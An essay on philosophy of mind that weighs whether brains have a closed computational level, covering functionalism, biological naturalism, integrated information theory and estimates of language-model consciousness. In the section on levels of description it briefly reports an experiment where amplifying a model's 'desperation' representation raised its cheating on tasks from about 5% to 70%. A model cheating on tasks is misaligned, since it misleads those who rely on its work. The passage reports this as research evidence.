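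An experiment also could not show that the higher level is not a cause in its own right. Two philosophers could agree on every transition probability of a system and on the result of every possible intervention, yet disagree about whether only the molecules produce the effects or the higher level produces them too. Effective information, the leak and every other measure built from those probabilities would have the same values whichever philosopher was right.

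## The argument from failed separation against computational functionalism

Computational functionalists need not decide whether mental states are causes in their own right, but they must hold that brains have a computational organisation. If human brains have minds because they run the right program, that program must run at some level of the brain. In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean (2024) argues that there is probably no such level.

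An earlier essay of McLean's, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, separates two versions of the view. Theoretical functionalism holds that a computer simulation of a brain, with physics perfect down to the atoms, would cause that brain's conscious experience. Practical functionalism holds that a much coarser simulation would do so too, on an ordinary computer that fits on the Earth's surface and keeps pace with the brain. McLean directs the argument from failed separation at the practical version:

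1. Practical functionalism needs a description of the brain that is simple enough for such a computer to run.
2. The description must be closed, so that the program can work out the brain's next state without any lower-level details.
3. It must be rich enough to fix the experience, so that someone with a complete theory of consciousness could read the experience off the program's state.
4. No description of the brain meets all three conditions. Patterns of spikes are simple but not closed, and adding the details that influence them makes the description ever more complex.
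5. Practical functionalism is therefore probably false.

McLean supports the fourth step with biological evidence, such as the effects of ATP, and with the evolutionary and energy arguments against a separation in brains. The experiments only partly support the step, because they do not show how large the leak is or whether a slightly richer description would remove it.

### What finer descriptions cost

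Simulating every atom in a brain would take far more computation than an ordinary computer on Earth could do. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* puts the number of atoms in a brain at 10²⁶. An exact simulation of N interacting quantum particles takes about 2^N operations per step, so even one step per second would require 2^(10²⁶) operations per second. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An approximate method whose number of operations grows with the cube of N would still need about 10⁷⁸ operations per step (the essay gives 10⁷⁵). McLean puts the limit for an ordinary computer on Earth at something like 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, operations per second.

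He estimates that a description in terms of spikes would need about 10¹⁵ adjustable values. If a computer used each value a thousand times per second, it would perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, which a large supercomputer can do. His limit therefore allows a description that needs a trillion times as much computation as the one in terms of spikes.

A rough calculation suggests that a simulation could include a lot of chemistry and stay within McLean's limit. Dividing the brain into cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide gives about 10¹⁵ cubes. Tracking the concentrations of 100 chemicals in each cube, with 10,000 updates per second and 100 operations per update, takes 10²³ operations per second. No existing machine can do this, but it is ten million times less than McLean's limit. He says that capturing all the biological dynamics may be intractable, and he would be right if the position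 of every molecule mattered. The evidence about ATP and neuropeptides doesn't show that it does, since concentrations might be enough.

The requirement to keep pace with the brain also concerns usefulness, not consciousness. A program that took a year to compute each second of brain activity would fail this requirement but still go through the same states in the same order. Its slowness would matter only if physical timing were part of the organisation that consciousness needs, a possibility Campero and colleagues discuss.

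### The same experience or any experience

In the comments on the essay, JBlack objected that even if no practical computer could perfectly replicate a particular brain, a simulation of a brain might still be conscious. McLean replied that he was arguing against the claim that a simulation would have the *same* experience as the brain it copies, and he edited the essay to make this clearer.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, doubted that functionalists need even that claim. In his example, a building manager sets a thermostat to either 20 °C or 20.1 °C without telling the tenant upstairs. The tiny difference in brain temperature changes when a few of the tenant's synapses release their transmitter, and the disturbance grows until the tenant has different thoughts in the two cases, but is still the same person with the same mind. Byrnes compares this to a video game built for two chips that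 round numbers differently. The same long series of button presses will eventually lead to different results, but both chips are running the same game.

In the last essay of the series, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean insists on sameness because, he argues, a program that doesn't fully specify the experience is at most one component of it. This is a fair standard, but a leak doesn't show that brains fail it. The tenant's two brains pass through different computational states, so functionalism predicts different experiences. A counterexample would need two systems in the same computational state with different experiences. A leak shows only that the same higher-level state can lead to different *next* states, so the second condition can fail while the third holds.

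### How closed is closed enough?

Exact closure is too strict a requirement. Charlie Steiner remarked in the same discussion that nearly every interesting system lacks it, including a laptop with a wiring fault. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and his claim became that the brain's possible higher levels are less closed than one might naively expect. The restated argument needs a limit on how far a level can depart from exact closure, and the essay doesn't give one.

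Functionalists can't drop the requirement altogether. Chalmers asks that a physical state of one type *reliably* cause a state of the next type. Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) goes further and includes lumpability in its definition of a system's own computational states, meaning that the group a state belongs to, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next group.

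Kanai and Ma also describe what a tolerance would have to guarantee. Let d(organisation) be the distance between the causal organisations of two systems, on some suitable measure, and d(experience) the distance between their experiences. They assume that there is a constant L for which

d(experience) ≤ L × d(organisation).

Suppose we measure experiences in units of the smallest difference a person can notice, and L is 5. A simulation whose organisation is within 0.2 of the brain's would then have an experience less than one unit away from the brain's.

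Nobody knows L, and we can't work it out from recordings of spikes, because it depends on how experience varies with organisation. The assumption could also be false. If a system is either conscious or not, we can set the distance between the two cases at 1. The inequality then implies that the organisation of any conscious system differs from that of any unconscious one by at least 1/L. No value of L will work if organisation can vary smoothly and consciousness switches on at a sharp threshold.

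Some evidence suggests that people can stay conscious through a wide range of physical changes in the brain. Seth Herd, who reports 23 years in computational neuroscience, points out that if consciousness needed every complex interaction in the brain, an external magnetic field or an electrolyte imbalance would make us lose it. Having a particular experience must depend more closely on physical details than being conscious at all does, since a fever or a glass of wine changes how things feel. Nate Showell adds that people can sometimes see a single photon, so molecular events can affect the contents of experience. But a cell in the eye amplifies the photon's effect into an electrical signal, and a higher-level description can include that signal while leaving out the molecules.

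Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulations, an error smaller than the brain's own noise, gives a usable tolerance without a value for L. The brain's noise already changes the course of its activity without destroying anyone's mind, so an error of the same size and kind should be harmless too. The error must be of the same kind because replacing a systematic influence with random variation could do damage even if the average error were small.

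### Moving to a finer level

When omitted physical details affect a computational level too much, a functionalist can add them as variables and call the richer description the program. McLean replies that this leads to a regress, as ATP illustrates, because each new variable depends on further ones.

If physics is complete, the regress ends at a full physical description of the brain, because no lower-level details are left out. Following it that far leads to theoretical functionalism, and the failed separation isn't an objection to that position. McLean rejects it because what a system computes seems to depend on how someone describes it, while consciousness doesn't. He considers this the most pressing problem for functionalism. The same worry is behind Putnam's rock argument, and the replies to Putnam apply here too. McLean's confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80%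 to about 30%. He writes that his objections to the two versions lowered it only a little at first, and that it fell further after he examined the arguments in favour and found them weak.

A finer level takes more computation to simulate and reduces the number of systems that could share a mind. In the lobster simulations, hundreds of thousands of different circuits produced a realistic rhythm. These circuits all run the same program if the program is just the rhythm, but each runs a different one if the program includes every property of the neurons and synapses. If closure requires the chemistry of every synapse, a functionalist would have to accept that no two people have ever run the same program, and that one person probably doesn't run the same program on two different days.

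This is less damaging than it sounds, because mental states can be coarser than the states of the program. Two chess programs with different code can both have their king in check. Two people could both be in pain while running different programs, if pain is a pattern that many programs can contain. The functionalist then has to say which patterns count as pain, and closure can't settle this, because the pattern itself need not be closed.

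The argument also depends on what the biological evidence is supposed to prove. Campero and colleagues distinguish several ways of reading the case against the neuron doctrine, the view that spikes are the only brain activity we need to explain the mind. A critic might take the evidence to show that the chemistry itself matters, that the processing has to be analogue, or that the computation is too complex for a digital machine to finish in a reasonable time. Or the evidence might only narrow down which algorithms could produce consciousness. Someone who moves to a finer level of description adopts this last reading, on which the evidence is no objection to digital consciousness.

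### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has an argument that seems to make the search for the right level unnecessary. As McLean retells it, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. You wake up and say that you are still conscious. The surgeon repeats the operation until no neurons remain, and you give the same answer every time. It would be strange if your experience vanished with one particular neuron. If it faded gradually, you would have failed to notice an enormous change in your own mind. Chalmers concludes that your experience would survive.

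The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that the argument has an "audience problem". It needs to persuade people who doubt that a silicon brain is conscious, and they have no reason to trust what a half-silicon patient reports. He is right, so the reports can't settle the question. But the sceptic has to accept the odd consequence that the patient's beliefs about their own experience become false while everything that produces those beliefs works as before.

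The failed separation also makes the chip harder to design. If neurons affected each other only through electrical pulses, the chip could be a small computer with wires. If transmitters matter in detail, the chip needs detectors for each kind all over its surface, a simulation of what the molecules do inside the cell, and a supply of chemicals to make new transmitters, perhaps from the ones that arrive. Such a chip would carry out many of the reactions instead of simulating them. McLean suspects the designers might find that only a neuron can do everything a neuron does.

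The argument is stronger if the surgeon replaces larger pieces, because only the surface of a piece has to exchange real chemicals with the surrounding tissue, and its inside can be a simulation. A cube of tissue 1 millimetre wide has a hundredth as much surface relative to its volume as one 10 micrometres wide. A human brain contains more than a million of the larger cubes, so the replacement would still be gradual.

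The computer doesn't have to fit inside the skull either. McLean rejects linking the chips to a computer built around a star because signals would take minutes to arrive. But a signal at the speed of light travels ten kilometres and back in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a computer in the same city would be fast enough.

The computer must still calculate how the missing tissue would have responded, and whether it can depends on how much detail the tissue's behaviour requires. If concentrations are enough, the replacement could conceivably be made on Earth. If every molecule matters, no machine could do it. The thought experiment therefore doesn't establish that a suitable level exists. It makes it hard to deny experience to a system that reproduces the brain at such a level, but it doesn't support practical functionalism if the only such level is the atomic one.

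### What a successful separation would leave open

If neuroscientists found a level of the brain that is simple, closed and rich enough to fix experience, practical functionalism would pass McLean's test, but that wouldn't show that it is true. In a gas held in two chambers, the number of molecules on the left is simple to compute and closed. It is also rich enough to fix the difference in pressure between the chambers at a given temperature. But a laptop that updates this number by the same rules has no such difference in pressure inside it. The three conditions let us infer the pressure difference from the count in any such container of gas, but they don't guarantee that everything that follows the same rules has a pressure difference.

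Addition is different, because a laptop that simulates an adding machine really does add. Functionalists think consciousness is like addition in this respect, while their critics think it is more like pressure. Finding a closed level can't show which side is right, since gases and adding machines both have one.

A failed separation is also inconclusive. It would make the brain's program harder to identify and copy, and the program would take more computation to run, but it could still be what makes the brain conscious. Thompson's evolved circuit had no clean logical level, but ordinary circuits with a clean one can tell the same two tones apart. A function can therefore exist separately from the messy system in which someone first found it. The dispute is about whether consciousness is a function of this kind.

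Rosas and colleagues allow for part of this limit when they separate multiple realisability from substrate independence. If spike patterns turned out to be closed, we would know that neurons with different mixtures of ion channels can carry the same pattern, but not that anything except neurons could. Rosa Cao, quoted by McLean, observes that Swiss cheese would make a terrible bicycle chain. Campero and colleagues note that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human would breathe out sand in an atmosphere with oxygen.

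Digital computers avoid many of these limits because a programmer can make them follow any computable rule. The variables in the rule then become numbers in memory, and the question is whether those numbers have the brain's organisation or only describe it.

### Simulation or instance

Simulating a storm doesn't make a computer wet, and two papers from 2026 disagree about whether simulating a brain could make it conscious. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it. Lerchner says functionalists misunderstand how physics relates to information, since symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process.

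Kanai and Ma think that the question runs together four relations between a computer and a brain:

- **External simulation:** an observer interprets the computer's states as standing for the brain's, as meteorologists do with a weather model.
- **Implementation:** the computer's physical states follow the transitions of the computation, for all the relevant inputs and disturbances and not only on one recorded run.
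- **Intrinsic realisation:** the computer implements the computation, and the division of its physical states into computational ones comes from its own dynamics instead of an observer's code.
- **Duplication:** the computer also reproduces the brain's physical make-up.

They hold that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. External simulation is too weak, and duplication is more than it needs.

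A small example shows what realisation adds to correct behaviour. A system stores two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit, u. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1. An outside observer sees only x. Kanai and Ma compare three devices that give the same outputs: a machine that keeps x and y in two registers and updates them in this way, an "unfolded" circuit with separate parts for every time step, and a table that lists the output for every history of inputs. (The unfolded circuit works only for a limited number of steps.)

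To hold y at 1 in the register machine, we fix one part, and this affects what the machine does from then on. In the unfolded circuit, no single part is y, so we would have to fix a different part for each step. The table has no y unless someone builds it to store and update one. The three devices therefore differ in internal organisation although they behave the same, and only the register machine realises the original system.

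Kanai and Ma prove from these definitions that if consciousness depends on intrinsic organisation, and a simulation realises the organisation of a conscious brain, the simulation has the same conscious properties. They admit that the proof is nearly immediate. It is useful mainly because anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious then has to say which part of the organisation is missing. It doesn't show that consciousness depends on organisation, or that any existing computer has the right kind.

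Lerchner's premise is convincing as a claim about what symbols mean, since nothing inside Block's device determines whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate. It is much less convincing as a claim about the causal pattern, which stays the same, and stays closed, however we label the voltages. Computers therefore have computational states of their own, in the sense Kanai and Ma need, though having such states may not be enough for experience.

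A system can have several intrinsic levels, and Kanai and Ma offer no rule for choosing the one that matters for consciousness. They are right that their theorem doesn't need such a rule, but we can't apply it to an actual brain without one. If separation failed and the brain's only closed levels were very fine, a computer would have to match the brain at that level of detail, or come close enough by a measure that nobody has yet defined.

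### Uploaded brains and present AI systems

An uploaded brain is a program made from a scan of a particular person's brain, and that person wants the program to have their own mind. Present AI systems don't copy any brain. The possible answers therefore have different consequences for the two cases:

| If this is true | An uploaded brain | A present AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical functionalism | Conscious, if the scan captures the right level | Could be conscious, if its program has the right organisation |
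| Only theoretical functionalism | Conscious if simulated atom by atom, which no ordinary computer could do; uncertain otherwise | Uncertain, because it contains no simulated brain physics |
| Consciousness requires intrinsic realisation | Conscious only if the computer realises the brain's organisation | Depends on what its own states and dynamics realise |
| Computers can only simulate consciousness | Not conscious, however accurate the copy | Not conscious |

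A failed separation would be a problem mainly for uploading. If memories and personality depend on fine chemical detail, a scan would have to record that detail, and the computer would have to use it. McLean uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term "mortal computation" for processing so closely tied to its hardware that it ends when the hardware does. He worries about a future full of unconscious simulations that people believe to be conscious but that have no moral value.

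The argument removes one reason to believe that AI systems are conscious, but gives no reason to believe that they aren't. If practical functionalism were true, the brain would prove that a fairly simple program can produce experience. Without practical functionalism, we lose that proof. But AI software already has the separation from physical details that brains may lack, and the argument leaves open whether the software's organisation is sufficient for consciousness. McLean still thinks that conscious AI is possible, and says that anyone who rules it out must explain what biology has that chips lack. He also says that if consciousness does something useful in animals, engineers might build the property responsible for it into AI while trying to improve its abilities.

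Someone could also accept computational functionalism and deny that digital machines can be conscious, on the grounds that the necessary computation is analogue, as Campero and colleagues explain. But *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* argues that if computers can be conscious at all, something close to functionalism is most likely true. On that view, evidence against functionalism should lower our confidence that present AI systems are conscious, but a leak in the brain's spikes is only weak evidence of this kind.

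## What other theories of mind make of the same failure

Computational functionalists need some level of the brain to be its program, so it is a problem for them if a level depends on the details beneath it, even if they can respond by moving to a finer level. Among theorists who look for the mind elsewhere, some count this failure as evidence for their own view and some can ignore it. For one theory, it would be a bigger problem than it is for functionalism.

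### Life as a condition for consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth, a neuroscientist who helped to devise dynamical independence, uses closure in his case against computational functionalism. Engineers guarantee closure in a properly working computer, but evolution does not guarantee it in a brain. Brain activity affects the diffusion of transmitters, the growth of synapses and the metabolism of cells, and these affect brain activity in turn. Seth therefore finds no sharp line in the brain between "mindware" and "wetware".

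One of his examples is a 2023 report by Chintaluri and Vogels that some spikes protect a neuron by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so part of its firing is maintenance. Whether a description at the level of spikes must therefore include this chemistry depends on whether the build-up can already be inferred from the neuron's earlier activity.

Seth also argues from energy. A program that can outlive its hardware needs continual error correction, and the energy this takes grows with the program. Brains use very little energy, so he infers that they can't be running such programs. The inference is too quick, because nerve fibres already restore some signals within that small supply. A brain that corrected only the most important signals might have a nearly closed level with modest energy use.

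A failed separation would make it harder to move a mind to silicon, but it wouldn't show that minds need life. Seth has a second argument that they do. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors, and our conscious perception is its best guess about what causes those signals. Some predictions concern the body and help keep it within safe limits, for example by raising blood pressure when we stand up. Seth links these predictions to emotions, which feel good or bad. Single cells also regulate themselves, and unlike computers, they rebuild their own parts and outer boundary. On this explanation of experience, the living material matters at every level.

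In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung reduces arguments of this type to two premises, that only living systems can have some feature F and that consciousness requires F. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes several other replies, which question both premises. Matthias Michel doubts the second. Sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, the quantity Seth uses to connect prediction with staying alive, and people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Fleming and Shea ask whether any of Seth's features occurs only where there is consciousness.

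These examples weaken Seth's evidence but don't refute his claim. If a feature is as common in unconscious processes as in conscious ones, finding it in conscious animals gives us little reason to think that consciousness depends on it. But Seth claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, so life can be present without consciousness, just as oxygen can be present without fire.

Kleiner questions the first premise in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. Engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing, chips that compute with continuous quantities, and robots with bodies. A biological naturalist who ties consciousness to one of these features may soon have to attribute life to a machine, while one who keeps switching to whatever machines still lack is only pointing to current gaps in engineering. Seth can accept the first outcome, since he thinks conscious AI becomes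 more plausible as AI becomes more lifelike. Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. This avoids the dilemma, but it would mean that we could not use a mathematical theory to tell which systems are conscious.

Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). On the first, consciousness requires some broad ability that ordinary computers will never have, because that ability depends on metabolism or another process they lack. On the second, a computer could match a conscious animal in every broad ability and still lack the fine-grained processes that make the animal conscious.

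A leak would support only the first kind of view, and only if the missing detail affected what the animal can do. Even then, a computer might approximate the detail. Schwitzgebel uses the frog as a test case. Someone who holds the first view and thinks frogs are conscious has to say that no ordinary computer could match a frog's abilities. Schwitzgebel thinks the trend in computing makes this doubtful. The second kind of view doesn't need a leak. If fine detail matters to experience but not to abilities, a computer could still lack what matters to experience even if the level that describes the abilities were perfectly closed.

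Schwitzgebel objects to the second kind that sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and that it would be odd if only ours could support experience. A biological naturalist can answer that all such creatures would presumably have some kind of metabolism, whatever their chemistry, and that chips have none. Schwitzgebel puts the burden of proof on anyone who draws the line there. That seems fair, since defenders of this view have already granted that a computer could have the same broad abilities as the aliens.

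### Computing without a separate program

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) agree with functionalists that the brain computes but deny that it runs anything like software. Milinkovic summarises their view, biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. The brain's computation combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It runs across several scales at once, from ion channels to the whole brain, and no single layer is the program. In Milinkovic's words, "the algorithm is the substrate". A tight energy budget also shapes how the brain computes. On this view, the failure to separate the computation from its physical details is part of what makes the brain the kind of computer it is.

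Milinkovic adds that a machine made of another material could be conscious if it performed the right kind of computation. This is hard to reconcile with the slogan, because if a brain and a machine can share a kind of computation, some description fits both and ignores their differences. That description is higher-level, however much detail it keeps. Milinkovic and Aru can accept this, because their shared description would include things like electric fields and ion flows, and they can say that a digital computer calculating those fields doesn't have them. But this returns them to the dispute with functionalists over whether a simulation of a process is an instance of it, and the failure to separate the levels doesn't settle that dispute.

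The claim that changing the implementation changes the computation also doesn't hold in general. Crabs with different mixtures of ion channels produce the same stomach rhythm over the temperatures they normally meet. Separately, scarce energy may explain why the brain's levels are so entangled without being something that consciousness requires, just as a shortage of paper may explain why a poet wrote short poems that would read the same on a larger sheet.

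Philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski also tie computation to the physical system. On their mechanistic accounts, an organised mechanism computes through the way its parts interact, much as a heart pumps blood. Piccinini thinks nervous systems compute with both continuous and discrete signals, which makes their computation depend more on its material than a digital computer's does.

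Analog machines show why accounts like these may not need Marr's split between algorithm and implementation. If a wire carrying 3 milliamps joins a wire carrying 4, the wire leaving the junction carries 7. The junction has added two numbers without using digits or following a sequence of steps. The philosopher Corey Maley argues that an analog machine represents a number by a physical quantity that grows and shrinks with it. The addition is then just the currents combining, so it is hard to name a separate procedure that the wires implement.

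The junction still has a closed higher-level description. The outgoing current depends on the two incoming currents, not on which electrons make them up, and it would be the same in copper or silver. A brain could therefore have a closed description in continuous quantities, such as the firing rates of large populations of neurons, without having anything like a digital program. The main difficulty for such a description is the build-up of noise.

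Seth accepts that functionalists could adopt such a broader notion of computation, but he thinks they would have less reason to, because much of the appeal of their view was that minds could run on many materials. Losing that appeal doesn't make the broader view less likely to be true.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) raise a more basic objection in *From Maps to Metabolism*. To describe a mechanism as computing, someone has to choose which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends and what its states stand for, and they argue that the physical facts don't determine these choices. Closure partly answers this objection, because the observer doesn't choose which groupings leak. But it doesn't fix the boundary, as the lamp and its button showed, and it doesn't give the states any significance for the system itself, which Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness requires. A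 mechanist can reply that a theory of computation doesn't have to be a theory of consciousness. As Seth notes in discussing Piccinini, some aspects of the mind could be computational while consciousness is not.

### Physical causes at one grain

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identify an experience with the way the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states. Φ (phi) measures how much of this cause-effect structure would be lost if we cut the system into separate parts. Suppose two cells can each be on or off. If each copies the other's last state, cutting the connections between them removes those constraints, so the pair is integrated. If each copies only its own last state, the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero.

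We could divide a brain into molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and follow it by the millisecond or by the second. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes IIT's exclusion postulate, under which only the division with the most integrated information counts. That division doesn't have to be closed, so a leak in the brain's spikes could change the calculation of Φ but wouldn't be an objection to the theory.

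A computer can also have a perfectly separate higher level without the integrated structure of the system it simulates. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The small system has 16 possible states and the computer has 2¹¹⁷, or about 10³⁵. If we look at the computer once per simulated step, we can read the small system's four values from the computer's state, and those values follow the small system's rules. The computer therefore has a closed higher level that runs the same process. But the four gates form a single integrated system, while the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. Some small groups of its gates have a little, but their structures are unrelated to the system it simulates.

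Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties that matter to IIT as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

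Under integrated information theory, two systems can match in every transition between states and still differ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small circuits that count coins. They give the same outputs, and their overall states follow the same transition diagram, but their parts are connected differently. The first forms a single three-unit system with a Φ of about 21, while the other two divide into systems differently and have different cause-effect structures. IIT therefore distinguishes circuits that the measures of closure and epsilon-machines would treat as the same, because those depend only on the transition probabilities.

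David Chalmers has asked why IIT's own method doesn't make the computer conscious. As Campero and colleagues explain, if we search every way of grouping the parts for the one with the most integrated information, why wouldn't we find a grouping that matches the simulated system? Supporters answer that a finer grouping has more integrated information. Tononi and Koch expect the maximum in a computer to lie at the very fast timescale of its clock, and *Life as Plasmas* places it at individual gates, so the exclusion postulate rules out the simulated system. Nobody can calculate Φ for billions of transistors, so for real processors this answer relies on extrapolating from the analysis of small machines.

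In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a problem with testing IIT, called the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited number of steps, and its Φ is zero. Experimenters learn about other people's experiences from those people's words and behavior. Since the two networks would produce the same words and behavior, no such experiment could show that only the first is conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on the neuron-replacement story to raise a related difficulty. In these variations, the patient's reports stay the same while the causal structure that IIT requires disappears.

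*What we are is more than what we do* replies that what a system does is different from what it is, so functional tests alone can't decide whether it is conscious. This is consistent, but accepting IIT's conclusions about machines then requires accepting its starting assumptions. Supporters can still test the theory in people by checking whether approximations to Φ fall in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These tests can support IIT for brains, but they can't show that it is right about a machine with a different structure that behaves the same way.

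### Closure as the mark of consciousness

Information Closure Theory, which Acer Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats separation as the sign of consciousness. We don't experience the noisy activity of our individual neurons, nor do we experience our conversations as a single group mind. Chang and colleagues think the conscious process lies at a scale in between. They hypothesize that it is coarse-grained and has non-trivial closure with respect to its environment, meaning that its future can be predicted from its own state because that state already contains information about its surroundings.

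This theory uses the same measure that gave 2 bits to the plant whose internal clock keeps step with the seasons. Suppose the weather each day is sunny or cloudy at random, and a leaf opens the day after sunshine. The weather gives 1 bit about the leaf's next state, but the leaf's present state contains none of it, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. A reflex therefore scores zero, however reliable it is, while a process that models its environment scores highly. On this theory, a higher score means a higher level of consciousness.

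Biological naturalists can treat a failed separation as support for their view, but it is a problem for Chang and colleagues, whose theory would imply that we are barely conscious or not conscious at all if the brain had no closed or nearly closed level. Their measure comes in degrees, so a small leak would lower the score only slightly. The results from the rat cortex are compatible with the theory, since the firing rates of large populations of neurons may be nearly closed even though individual spikes are not. A level based on firing rates probably isn't nearly closed in the cerebellum, where millisecond timing between neurons matters.

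The main difficulty is that closure is easy to achieve. A hundred clocks could each track a different natural cycle, such as a tide or the orbit of a moon. If each contains 2 bits about its cycle and the cycles are independent, the collection scores 200 bits, but few people would think it a hundred times as conscious as the plant. A defender could accept the result, or could also require the parts to depend on one another, as IIT does. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes closure only one of the conditions for consciousness. The two theories also disagree about computers. A program that models its surroundings can be non-trivially closed whatever chip it runs on, while supporters of IIT would look at the chip.

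### How the choice of level changes the answer

A September 2026 report by Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth and Rosas, groups theories of consciousness by the level of description they take to be critical, meaning the coarsest level that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. The report adds two levels to Marr's three and assesses language models at each. The last column gives an optimist's reading of the evidence.

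| Level | What the description keeps | Typical theory | Do language models qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Behaviourism | Mostly |
| 2. Computational | The algorithm | Computational functionalism | Mostly |
| 3. Causal structure | How physical parts constrain one another | IIT | No |
| 4. Organismic | Self-maintenance and regulation of the body | Seth's biological naturalism | No |
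| 5. Organism and environment | The body's active engagement with its surroundings | Enactivism | Almost entirely no |

The same finding can count at one level and not at another. In one experiment that Chandaria and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened a language model's internal representation of desperation, and the model's rate of cheating on tasks rose from about 5% to about 70%. At level 2, the representation seems to work as an emotion does. At level 3, whether the finding counts depends on the chip, where the transistors that carry out one part of the calculation don't physically constrain those that carry out another. At level 4, the finding counts for little, because failing a task doesn't threaten the model's existence.

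To combine the levels, Chandaria and colleagues take a weighted average:

P(conscious) = Σ P(level i is critical) × P(the system has what level i requires).

The first factor comes from how much one believes each family of theories, and the second comes from the evidence. With equal weights of 0.2, the optimist's reading gives 0.397, so the scores for the five levels must add up to about 1.99. That is roughly the total if levels 1 and 2 score nearly 1 and the other three nearly 0. Putting 80% of the weight on the first two levels should then give about 0.8, and putting 10% there should give about 0.1. The report's results are 0.793 for people who favour the coarse levels and 0.099 for people who favour the fine levels, based on the same evidence.

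The lowest figure has another cause, which is that the sceptic grants language models only the conversational tests at level 1. With equal weights this gives 0.005, so the five scores add up to about 0.025, and no choice of weights could raise the result above that. Belief about levels can move the answer from 0.1 to 0.8 only because the optimist thinks language models do well at some levels and badly at others. A healthy adult human scores 1.000 and a thermostat 0.000 whatever the weights, because their evidence is the same at every level. All these figures are illustrations based on readings the researchers chose, not measurements of how likely language models are to be conscious.

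Chandaria and colleagues compare their results with those of the Digital Consciousness Model, which Derek Shiller and colleagues published in 2026. It gave the language models of 2024 a median probability of being conscious of about 0.08, down from a starting value of about 0.17. Language models scored well on approaches that emphasise cognitive complexity and badly on those that emphasise biology, and chickens did the reverse.

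One can object that the five levels don't form a single ladder. Level 5 covers more of the world than level 3, but it isn't obviously more detailed, and knowing that an animal regulates its temperature doesn't tell us how its cells are connected. A system can also satisfy a lower level without satisfying the ones above it. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome has the brain organisation of a conscious person but can't produce any of the behaviour that counts at level 1. Chandaria and colleagues use this case themselves, and their working model therefore treats satisfying one level as evidence about the next, not a guarantee. This answers most of the objection, because the weighted average doesn't need the levels to be nested.

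Language models can do well at level 2 and badly at level 3 because engineers have separated software from hardware. If the same program ran on a chip whose parts physically constrain one another, its outputs would be the same, but its assessment at level 3 might change. In ordinary people, all five kinds of organisation occur together, so observing them can't tell us which is critical. Computers can have some without the others, but we have no independent way to check whether a computer is conscious.
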